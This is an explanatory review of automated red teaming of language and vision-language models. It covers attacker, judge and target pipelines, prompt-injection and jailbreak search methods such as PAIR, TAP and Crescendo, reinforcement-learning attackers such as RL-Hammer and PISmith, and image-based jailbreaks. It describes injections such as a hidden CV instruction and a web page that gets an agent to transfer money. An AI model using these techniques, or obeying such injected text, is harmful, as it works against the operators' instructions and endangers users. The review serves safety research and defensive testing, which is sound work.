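# Using One Generative Model to Attack Another: What Automated Red Teaming Measures and Who Gains as Models Improve

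## Attacker, target and judge: how an automated attack pipeline is put together

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, so that its owners learn of a weakness before someone hostile does. An attack on a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content on request) is usually a question, document, picture or other input that gets the model to do something its developer tried to prevent. At first people wrote these inputs by hand, and many still do. In automated red teaming, a second generative model writes them.

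The pipeline has three parts. An attacker model writes the input. The target, which may be a model on its own or a whole product, responds to it. A judge, which can be a short program, another model or a person, decides whether the response counts as a failure. The defender is the party that wants the target to withstand the attack, and often also runs the test.

### The first experiments

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, set out this design. It argued that paying annotators to write tests by hand did uncover failures, but the expense limited how many they found and how varied those were. Its cautionary example was Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took down within 16 hours of its launch in 2016, after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft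 had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind those users exploited.

The researchers' target was a chatbot running on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, but with a different prompt. As the judge, they trained a much smaller model to recognise offensive replies. In the simplest run, they gave the attacker only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. The judge classified 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 18,444 in total, although only about 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive.

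They then used the judge's scores to improve the attacker. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, in this case offensive replies from the chatbot. At its most aggressive setting, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, about eleven times as often as the untrained attacker. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as it kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This repetition, called mode collapse, makes the success rate hard to interpret, because the trained attacker may well have found fewer distinct weaknesses than the untrained one.

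Changing the judge allowed the same pipeline to detect other harms. A search for runs of 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. The real numbers included around 200 helplines, some of which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. In whole conversations with a provocative attacker, offensive replies became more common over time.

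Of the 100 phrases most strongly tied to offensive replies in the automated test, 37 did not occur in an earlier dataset of people's attacks on chatbots. The human questions were also far more often offensive themselves (36%), so the two methods probably tested different things. Perez and colleagues recommended their method as one tool among many. An attacker model inherits the biases of its training data and may neglect whole topics, and the judge misses some offensive replies and flags some harmless ones. A finding of low risk also depends on which questions were asked. Requests for home addresses produced a single, apparently made-up address, and the team concluded that the risk was low, but a more inventive attacker might have shown that it was higher.

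### One goal, three rounds

In that first half-million-question run, the attacker received no feedback. In newer pipelines, the attacker usually sees how its last attempt fared and uses that result to write the next one. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of training tasks from OpenAI, describes this cycle as propose, evaluate, revise. One of its examples is harmless enough to follow from start to finish.

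The target has a system message, the standing instructions that a service's operator places before any conversation. It tells the target not to reveal the PIN 1234. The attacker's goal is to extract the PIN. It can write only the user's message, and it has a query budget, a fixed number of times it may try a message on the target. The judge is a few lines of code that look for the PIN in the reply. With a budget of three, a run might go like this.

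In the first round, the attacker requests the PIN directly. The target refuses, the program finds no PIN in the reply, and the attacker receives the reply with a failure notice. In the second round, the attacker claims to be someone entitled to the PIN. The target refuses again but reveals that the PIN has four digits. The program counts this as another failure, even though the attacker has gained information. In the third round, the attacker requests help with a harmless-looking task whose correct result contains the PIN, without mentioning secrets. The target completes the task, the PIN appears in the reply, and the program records a success.

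The feedback to the attacker can be simple. In *CLaaS* (2026), which uses the same OpenAI tasks, the attacker learns whether the target broke its instructions and sees the checker's comments and the target's reply. An attempt that the checker cannot grade does not count as a success, and the attacker is asked for a clearer one.

This kind of feedback helps the attacker considerably. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attacker model of the same name, compared two attackers given the same number of queries on these tasks. One made independent attempts, and the other saw the results of its earlier attempts. The second broke the target on more tasks, and its lead was clearest at large query budgets. The same scores can also be used to train the attacker, so that it improves between runs as well as within them.

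Guo and colleagues deliberately gave the PIN task rules that a program can check, and they left out jailbreaks because no program can settle whether a piece of advice is harmful. Most researchers use other models to judge harm, which makes the judging much messier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is a recent example. The attackers were freely downloadable models without the usual safety training, since an ordinary model might refuse to write attacks. The targets were three Anthropic models. During each attack, a fast scorer rated the replies, and its ratings guided the search. Afterwards, five models from five vendors voted on everything the scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as a success if it got at least four votes.

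The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the target and the attack method. Over the same 6,840 attempts, the panel's strictest judge labeled 20.0% harmful and its most lenient labeled 66.5% harmful.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Getting the PIN out is a prompt injection, which people often confuse with a jailbreak. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that writers say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreak". A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a virus spread more easily, and the harm lies in the content of that help. The target failed in the third round because a user's message overrode an instruction from someone with more authority, even though the four-digit PIN is itself harmless.

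So prompt injection presupposes a ranking of who may instruct the model. Guo and colleagues put the system message first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and last the output of tools such as a web search. They also state exactly how a model should resolve conflicts. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then:

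Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role's instructions narrow the set of replies allowed by the roles above it, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no allowed reply. In the example, the system message forbids revealing the PIN, and the user asks for it. No reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request, and refusing is the right answer.

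A direct prompt injection is in the message the user types, while an indirect one is in something else the model reads while doing its job. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Here the user, the recruiter, is the victim. An attack can do more harm when the target is an agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or a terminal. The goals that Wallace and colleagues set their attacker included stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

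NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Its taxonomy of attacks compares this to SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. David C considers the comparison dangerous. SQL injection can be prevented because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and there is no obvious way to separate instructions from data. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never eliminate it.

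The two kinds of attack overlap somewhat. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, and if a developer writes a safety policy into the system message, as Guo and colleagues suggest, a successful jailbreak also violates the ranking of authority. Knowing what the judge checked is more helpful for interpreting a result than knowing which label the researchers chose.

### The threat model comes first

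If the attacker in the PIN example could edit the system message, it would delete the instruction and succeed every time, which would reveal nothing about the target. Every result therefore depends on the threat model, the set of rules that specifies the attacker's goal, the information it has, what it can change and the resources it can use.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a threat model as a triple (s, D, C). The ideal criterion s takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response is truly a failure and 0 if not. D is a probability distribution over the goals an attacker might have, and C covers conditions such as resources and information. Experiments must use a judge that approximates s and a list of test requests in place of D, and either can be a poor substitute.

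*GPT-Red* gives a detailed example of such rules. The attacker may alter one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small number of unimportant files, but never privileged files such as the user's own configuration file for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can query the target a limited number of times, and after a query it sometimes sees everything the target did, often with the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. Programs and models check each attack and reject those that break the rules, and a rejected attack earns no reward in training. Wallace and colleagues consider these checks necessary because attackers have many ways to "cheat" by editing things that no real adversary could change.

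Franco's attackers saw only the target's text replies. Both studies describe their access as black-box because neither attacker could inspect the target's weights, but the attacker in Wallace and colleagues' study had much more to work with. That study's success rates show what a well-equipped tester inside the company can do, while Franco's are closer to what an outsider with an ordinary account can do. Wallace and colleagues note that one of their main tests overstates the success of real attackers, because it leaves out the protections around the model in a product.

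### Counting successes

The usual summary of an attack pipeline's results is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two common definitions that can give very different results. In the PIN run, one of the attacker's three attempts worked, so the rate per attempt is 33%. The attacker had one goal and reached it, so the rate per goal is 100%.

Franco divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts. One part of the study applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play framings, to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The panel confirmed 80 of these as jailbreaks, or 0.17%. If each of the 80 came from a different request, the rate per request would be 1.0%, six times as high.

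Chouldechova and colleagues observe that an attack success rate usually reports the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that succeed. *GPT-Red* uses it this way in its comparison of query strategies, where a task counts as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. The rate then depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, the chance of reaching a goal against the same target rises from 1% with one try to 98% with 392 tries, the number per goal in one jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.

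Both definitions are valid. For a secret like the PIN, one leak is as bad as fifty, so the rate per goal is the natural choice. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how much effort each success takes an attacker. Readers can learn very little from a percentage reported without the budget and the counting rule.

Even with those supplied, it can be unclear how much of a success rate is due to a weak target, a skilled attacker or a lenient judge. It is harder to say how the rate changes as models improve, because attackers and targets improve at the same time. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the more resistant GPT-5.6. If both sides keep improving, breaking a system could become either easier or harder relative to protecting it.

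## How an attacker model searches for attacks and learns to find them

An attacker model can search for an attack by trying variations until one works, without any change to its weights. Its developers can also train it, adjusting the weights so that it writes stronger attacks from the start. The best-known search algorithms date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines for evaluating new methods. In much of the recent work on prompt injection, researchers train the attacker instead.

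### Searching with a fixed model

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), is the simplest of the search algorithms. It uses the same kind of loop as the PIN example. After each failure, the attacker receives its last prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, and writes a new prompt. PAIR needs only to query both models, not to access their weights. GCG, a well-known alternative at the time, used the target's weights to compute a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that made the target comply. PAIR's prompts are readable text, and it found jailbreaks within twenty queries, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a more than 250-fold improvement on attacks such as GCG.

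*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, an algorithm that turns this single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt. To save queries, TAP discards those that look unlikely to work and sends only the rest to the target. The judge scores the target's replies, and the attacker then revises only the highest-scoring prompts. TAP jailbroke models including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on more than 80% of the test prompts, with fewer queries than earlier black-box methods.

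Both algorithms try to fit the whole attack into one message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) described and automated Crescendo, which spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with a harmless general question and escalates gradually, building each message on the target's last reply. A defence that holds against single messages can fail against this approach. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful output inside the model. Earlier work had found that unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average against this defence. With up to ten turns and ten backtracks (fresh tries after dropping a message that failed), an attacker running Crescendo had a success rate of 54.2%. The judge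 that scored the attacks was not always right, so the researchers also carried out five of them by hand to confirm that they worked.

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) give the attacker model a set of persuasion techniques in advance. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) used a catalogue of these techniques to build a model that rewrites plain harmful requests persuasively. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) counts forty techniques in the catalogue, including appeals to authority, emotion and urgency. In its basic form, PAP rewrites a request once per technique and uses no feedback from the target. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) ran PAP as a baseline, applying the five most effective techniques to 200 harmful requests to produce 1,000 prompts.

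*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) differs from all of these because it aims for a varied collection of attacks. It sets up a grid with, for example, risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. At each step, the algorithm picks a prompt already in the grid and a cell to fill. The attacker rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, the target replies, and a judge compares the reply with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The algorithm keeps the more effective prompt. This works because attacks often carry over from one cell to another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a prompt about criminal planning may need only small changes to work for cybercrime. But someone has to choose the rows and columns, so the search covers only the kinds of variety that person thought of. *RainbowPlus* (2025) also criticised the original version for storing only one prompt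 per cell and for its slow pairwise comparisons.

PAIR and TAP are still regular baselines in 2026. PAP and Rainbow Teaming still appear in comparison tables, sometimes with figures copied from older papers. PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool, can run Crescendo automatically. TAP has probably aged best. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper on prompt injection, calls TAP "widely used in practice" and gave it 250 attempts per task in its own tests. The other search attack in those tests evolves a grid of candidates, much as Rainbow Teaming does.

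### The reward, and what happens without novelty

PAIR and TAP start again with every new goal, while a trained attacker carries what it has learned from one goal to the next. In reinforcement learning, it writes attacks, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned a high reward. The choice of reward therefore largely determines what kind of attacker comes out. A sensible reward has three terms:

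R = S × V × N

S is success, the judge's score for the target's reply. V is validity, which measures whether the attack pursues the assigned goal and has a usable form. N is novelty, the attack's difference from earlier ones. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them makes the reward zero, so an original attack that fails earns nothing. Some designs score validity separately. In an example from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an untrained attacker added commentary that revealed its intent to the target. This would earn it a low prompt-quality score whatever the target replied.

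An invented example shows what the novelty term does. Suppose an attacker makes two attempts and knows two valid tricks. Trick A works 90% of the time and trick B works 60% of the time. N is 1 for a new trick and 0 for a repeated one. Using A twice then scores 0.9 on average, because the repeat scores nothing, while using A and then B scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Without the novelty term, using A twice scores 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 for A and then B. Training then pushes the attacker to use A every time, and once it stops trying B, it can't learn to do B better. This is mode collapse, and it explains why Perez and colleagues' most aggressive attacker kept asking about being invisible.

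Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, built an early attacker that included all three terms. They split the job in two. First, a language model drew up a long list of goals, each with a sample attack and a yes-or-no question for the judge. If the goal was to make the target promote daily exercise, the judge had to say whether the reply urged daily exercise. Then they trained the attacker on these goals with the reward

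R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length.

R_example is higher when the attack resembles the sample attack for its goal, which keeps the attacker on the subject. R_length penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by padding them. Together they serve as the validity term. For novelty, the attacker wrote a sequence of attacks on the same goal, and each one after the first earned

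R_style = 1 − (its greatest similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence).

The team calculated similarity from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. Otherwise, two prompts that use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article, would look quite different if they were about different crimes.

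They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals not used in training, making ten attempts at each. The table gives average results for jailbreaks. Attacks that are all alike would score 0 for variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one sample attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
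| Trained with goal questions and sample attacks, no novelty term | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The second row is close to Perez and colleagues' recipe, and its collapse is almost total. It lacks more than the novelty term, however, so the last two rows make a fairer comparison. There the novelty term raised variety of style by about half and lowered the success rate by ten points. (The success rates varied considerably between training runs, so the ten points are less certain than they look.)

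These success rates also overstate how often the attackers reached their assigned goals. An attack counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, whatever the reply was about. Measured by the goal-specific questions, the attacker trained only for success reached its goals 0% of the time, the attacker without the novelty term 15%, and the attackers with it 3%. The attacks therefore varied mostly in how they got some harmful reply. The same method did much better on indirect prompt injections, where the goal question alone determined success. An untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the fully trained one 35%, and their attacks had nearly the same overall variety.

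*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding an attacker model for attacks that differ from its past ones encourages variety at first, but less as training goes on.

### Learning from rare successes: RL-Hammer and PISmith

Against a strong defence, training can stall for a more basic reason, which is that almost nothing works. RL-Hammer and PISmith are two answers to this problem, both designed for prompt injection. Both use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the attacker writes a group of K attacks on the same goal. Attack i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm converts this into an advantage,

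Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, used groups of 15. If all 15 attacks fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If exactly one works, its advantage is about 3.7 and each failure's is about −0.27, so nearly all the encouragement goes to the wording of one lucky attempt. The attacker starts to copy it, its output becomes more uniform, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works broadly. Yin and colleagues call this entropy collapse, entropy being a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's output is.

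*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, which gets around the shortage of successes by training the attacker against a defended model and an undefended one at the same time. The attacker, Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, learns from its early successes against the undefended model. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of what such an attacker learns. A user asked an agent to open a scone recipe on a web page that also contained a request to transfer $500. The agent ignored the plain request. After 20 passes through the training data, the attacker had surrounded the request with assurances that everything was already authorised, and the agent made the transfer. A version of the agent trained to resist injections still refused.

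PISmith trains the attacker without the easier target and changes the training algorithm in two ways. When the attacker's entropy falls below a set level, the attacker earns a bonus for less predictable output, and the bonus is larger while successes are rare. The algorithm also multiplies the advantage of a success by up to five when successes are rare. With one success in 15, the multiplier is about 4.5, which raises that attack's advantage from 3.7 to nearly 17. Yin and colleagues tested both changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Across 13 benchmarks, plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts. Adding only the multiplier raised this to 9%, while adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 57%. This difference makes sense, since the multiplier does little for an attacker that has no successes. With both changes, the attacker reached 87%, although it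 had trained on just 100 examples from one of the benchmarks.

Neither method prevents mode collapse, because both define variety too superficially. PISmith's bonus rewards unpredictable words, and it shrinks once the attacker starts to succeed. The instructions in these experiments also told the attacker what kind of pretext to use, which must have narrowed the range of attacks from the start. RL-Hammer has optional rewards for differences in wording or meaning, but He and colleagues point out that its developers reported the attacker earning these rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

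He et al. tried to measure the variety of strategies directly. For each successful injection, a language model wrote a note on how the injection had diverted the agent, and an algorithm condensed the notes into a list of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks that the attacker had never seen. If an attacker keeps discovering strategies, this score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against one target and 0.35 against another, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

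Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns a novelty reward only when an attack works. The reward is 1 minus the degree to which strategies it has already used explain the new attack. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The test favours it somewhat, since its reward uses the same kind of score, but that does not easily explain why the other two attackers plateaued. OpenAI's GPT-Red gets some of its pressure towards novelty from defenders that improve while it trains.

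### Goals held out from training

The attackers in these experiments mostly faced the kinds of goal they had trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether an attacker could learn to pursue any goal described in words. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. They used some for training and held back others that datasets on harmful content rarely or never include.

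For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for the judge. Combining these gave 36,220 training prompts. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had been through ordinary safety training. Its reward was 1 for an attack that worked, 0 for one that failed, and −0.2 for output too garbled to contain an attack. This reward covers success and a simple kind of validity, but not novelty.

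On goals from training, the success rate rose from 33.89% to 85%. On the held-out goals it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, or to 37.8% for the best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B itself. Some of the skill carried over to the held-out goals, but the gain was much smaller. The judges also differed. A large model with the checklists judged the training goals, while garak's programs, which look for specific patterns, judged the held-out ones. On some held-out goals every attacker scored zero because the automatically written prompts had drifted away from what garak was checking. On some, the success rate peaked early in training, which may mean that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

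Mode collapse was milder than one would expect from training without a novelty term. Successful attacks from the untrained model were only slightly more varied than those from the trained models, probably because the training prompts supplied so many examples and disguises. When the team added a novelty term, some runs produced attackers that were more successful and more varied on held-out goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

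### Learning what to ask the attacker for

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, presents a method that falls between search and training. The attacker's weights stay fixed, and a much smaller model learns which instructions to give it. The method builds on WildTeaming, an earlier system that draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet, combines them at random, and tells the attacker to write a prompt from each combination. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so random choice wastes many attempts.

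The new system makes the choice with a network of about 2,200 weights. In each round it draws 500 random combinations, and the network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score from each estimate's range and picks the combination with the highest score. Combinations with uncertain estimates sometimes score highest, so the system keeps exploring. The attacker writes the prompt, the target replies, and the system uses the judge's verdict to update the network. The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded, which works as a crude novelty term.

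Over 10,000 rounds against Llama-3-70B, random choice succeeded 8.8% of the time. A cautious setting, which explores more, succeeded 15.5% of the time, and an aggressive one 45.0%. The aggressive setting again produced more successes but less variety. Its 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 different harmful requests, and its attacks resembled one another more than those from random choice. The cautious setting's 1,552 successes came from 1,321 requests, and its attacks were about as varied as random ones.

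Zymet and colleagues also report a 93.4% success rate against Llama-3-70B on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 24.4% for TAP, 21.5% for PAIR and 16.1% for PAP. Those comparison figures come from an earlier paper. The new system had up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 rounds of practice on other requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, the most comparable rival, invents its own tactics and stores the ones that work. It reached 67.2% with the same limit on attempts. The comparison doesn't include random choice. At 8.8% per attempt, 150 independent attempts would almost always include a success, so a good part of the 93.4% may come from the number of attempts allowed.

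### Access, cost and transfer

Yin and colleagues counted the queries that several methods sent to the same target over 1,700 test cases.

| Method | All queries | Share spent on training | Queries per test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 32,000 | 47% | 10 |
| RL-Hammer | 47,000 | 64% | 10 |
| PAIR | 74,460 | none | about 44 |
| TAP | 82,110 | none | about 48 |

PISmith used 15,000 queries for training and then needed about 34 fewer per case than PAIR, so it uses fewer queries in total after roughly 440 cases. Training therefore saves queries over thousands of attacks against one target, but not for a handful of goals. He and colleagues likewise consider TAP a strong final test of a defence but too resource-intensive for producing training data in bulk. PISmith also succeeded on 87% of single attempts, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer, 16% for PAIR and 11% for TAP. All of these attackers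 started from the same small model, though, and a stronger one might have helped PAIR and TAP more.

The totals depend heavily on the training schedule. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), RL-Hammer's released settings generate 32 attacks per training case in each of 20 passes. With the 310 training cases in *Heads of Security* (2026), those settings would produce 198,400 attacks, compared with 15,000 in Yin and colleagues' test. When *AutoDojo* gave RL-Hammer and PISmith their full published schedules, both did better against nearly every defence, PISmith by a wide margin. *AutoDojo*'s own attack was still the strongest against eight defences.

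The number of queries also measures only part of the computing a search needs. Zymet and colleagues needed 70 to 120 GPU hours for each 10,000-round run. Runs that chose at random took about as long, since nearly all the computing went into running the attacker, target and judge.

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so each run yields at most one attack. Any variety comes from the goals and the attacker model's tendencies. A trained attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks, but many may be the same trick in different words.

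Every method here except GCG can work without the target's weights. The practical limit is how many failed attacks the target's owner will tolerate, since thousands from one account would be easy to notice. Even so, *Heads of Security* trained an RL-Hammer attacker against a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through a commercial service. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a trained attacker that performed competitively with RL-Hammer while assuming a much smaller query budget and less access to the target's environment and tasks.

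An outsider can also practise on a model that anyone can download and then attack the protected one. Many of the injections in *Learning to Inject* worked on other models and tasks. Zymet and colleagues trained their aggressive selector on Mistral-7B, an easier target, and used it unchanged against Llama-3-70B. It succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a selector trained on Llama-3-70B and 8.8% for random choice. Against Mistral-7B, the selector trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well as the one trained on Mistral-7B itself (55.5% versus 56.7%). With the cautious setting, the selector trained on Mistral-7B did slightly better against Llama-3-70B than the one trained on Llama-3-70B (18.4% versus 15.5%). A likely reason is that an easy model provides more successes to learn from, which is also the reason for RL-Hammer's second target.

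## Experiments with generated images

The attacks described so far used only text. Many models now also accept images, which enter the model by a different path. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into the same form as text tokens. The language model then processes the text and image together. MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023 that appears often in these experiments, connects an existing encoder to an existing language model through a single added layer.

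This path can bypass protections built for text. A filter that scans the user's message won't detect a word drawn inside an image. The language model's safety training may also transfer poorly to images, and teaching a model to follow instructions about images can weaken its earlier safety training, according to prior research cited in *VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026).

Attack images come in three kinds. The first is an ordinary picture with small pixel changes computed from gradients. A program calculates how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the encoder's output, which requires the weights of the target or of a stand-in model. In a common setup, each pixel value can change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. After 300 rounds of tiny adjustments, the encoder's output for an empty road might resemble its output for a road with a stop sign. The second kind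 is text rendered as a picture, such as the written request in the well-known FigStep attack. The third is a new scene that an image generator makes from a written description.

Gradient attacks don't need a generative attacker, but attacks that use rendered text or new scenes need one to write the text or scene description and to rewrite it when the target refuses.

### A loop that draws its own pictures

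*IDEATOR* (2024) was, by its own account, the first to use a vision-language model as the attacker. It used MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target, and Stable Diffusion 3 generated the images. It chose MiniGPT-4 as the attacker partly because its language model rarely refuses to write attacks.

In the first round, the attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a message and a description of an image. Stable Diffusion draws the image, and the target replies to the image and message together. In round n, the attacker looks at the last image Iₙ₋₁ and the last reply Rₙ₋₁ and produces an analysis Aₙ of what went wrong, a new message Tₙ and a new description Dₙ:

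(Aₙ, Tₙ, Dₙ) = Attacker(Iₙ₋₁, Rₙ₋₁)
Iₙ = Generator(Dₙ)
Rₙ = Target(Iₙ, Tₙ)

The target receives only the current image and message, so each attack has to work in a single turn. The attacker started seven separate lines of attack on each goal, with up to three rounds for each, so it could make at most 21 queries per goal.

The researchers tried 100 harmful goals and read the replies themselves, counting a reply as a success only if its harmful content was relevant and usable. The attack success rate was 94%, with an average of 5.34 queries per success. But MiniGPT-4 was weakly defended and complied with 35% of the goals without any attack.

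Results with fewer queries suggest that, on this target, feedback contributed less than the design implies and a new attempt helped about as much as a round of feedback. A single image and message succeeded on 45% of goals. Seven separate first attempts without feedback succeeded on 85%, while nine queries, arranged as three lines of three rounds, succeeded on 80%.

When the team tested images and messages separately, the images reached 85% and the messages 86%, so the images were not clearly stronger. The two failed on different subjects, which is probably why combining them worked better. The target refused messages about crime more often, while images worked less well for hate speech and self-harm.

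### Learning which pairs work

IDEATOR keeps its attacker's weights fixed, but Liao and colleagues trained their attacker, a small language model called Vicuna-7B, separately for each harmful request. The attacker writes a text, which a program renders as a picture, and a description, which Stable Diffusion draws. The program places both pictures in a three-by-three grid with seven unrelated photographs, which are meant to divide the target's attention. The message sent with the grid is always the same and contains nothing harmful.

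Training produces a probability distribution q over pairs (t, d), so that the attacker can generate many different attacks on one request. It maximises the average of

log J + log P(t, d) − log q(t, d),

where J is the judge's score for the target's reply, between 0 and 1, and P measures how plausible the pair is as ordinary writing. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so this is close to the S × V × N reward of the previous section. The novelty term is 1/q, which is large for pairs that the attacker seldom writes. When the team dropped P and q from the formula, success on a sample of 50 requests fell from 80% to 62%, because the attacker settled on a few narrow tricks. Here, unlike in Beutel and colleagues' experiment, the pressure towards variety raised the success rate.

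The attack made up to 40 queries per request, in five batches of eight, and stopped at the first success. On 200 requests from HarmBench, it succeeded against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, 65.0% of the time as scored by a trained classifier and 70.5% as scored by GPT-4o-mini, an average of 67.75%. Averages for the other three targets ranged from 60.5% to 76.5%. The best earlier method succeeded only 14.0% of the time against GPT-4o, but it makes one fixed attack per request, so some of the difference comes from the extra tries.

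A comparison on GPT-4o-mini is fairer because the untrained attacker had at least as many attempts as the trained one. The untrained attacker succeeded on 8% of requests and the trained one on 66%. Feedback mattered much more here than in *IDEATOR*, probably because untrained attacks seldom work on GPT-4o-mini, so repeating them gains little.

Most of the attack's success came from the rendered text. Against Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, the full design succeeded 80% of the time. A grid with rendered text but no drawn scene succeeded 66% of the time, and a grid with two drawn scenes but no text succeeded 34% of the time. The test used only 50 requests, so the difference between 66% and 80% is seven requests. A filter that reads text in images lowered the full attack's success rate only to 70%, but ETA, a defence that checks safety while the model is answering, lowered it to 22%.

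### Ordinary photographs and newer targets

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story*, dropped the image generator. Their system, MemJack, uses an ordinary photograph without changing any pixels. One agent picks out an object or a relationship in the scene and links it to a harmful goal. Another writes a question that seems to be about the photograph, so that neither the picture nor the wording looks harmful by itself. A third judges the reply and suggests a repair or a different object. A shared memory stores the strategies that worked on earlier photographs.

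MemJack got an unsafe reply from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus on 71.48% of 5,000 photographs, with up to 20 rounds allowed per photograph. Successful attacks took 5.18 rounds on average. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, judged the replies. On a sample of 1,000 final replies, Qwen3Guard labelled 68.7% unsafe, GPT-5-mini 62.6% and Claude Haiku 70.9%, so the result does not depend much on which of the three is the judge.

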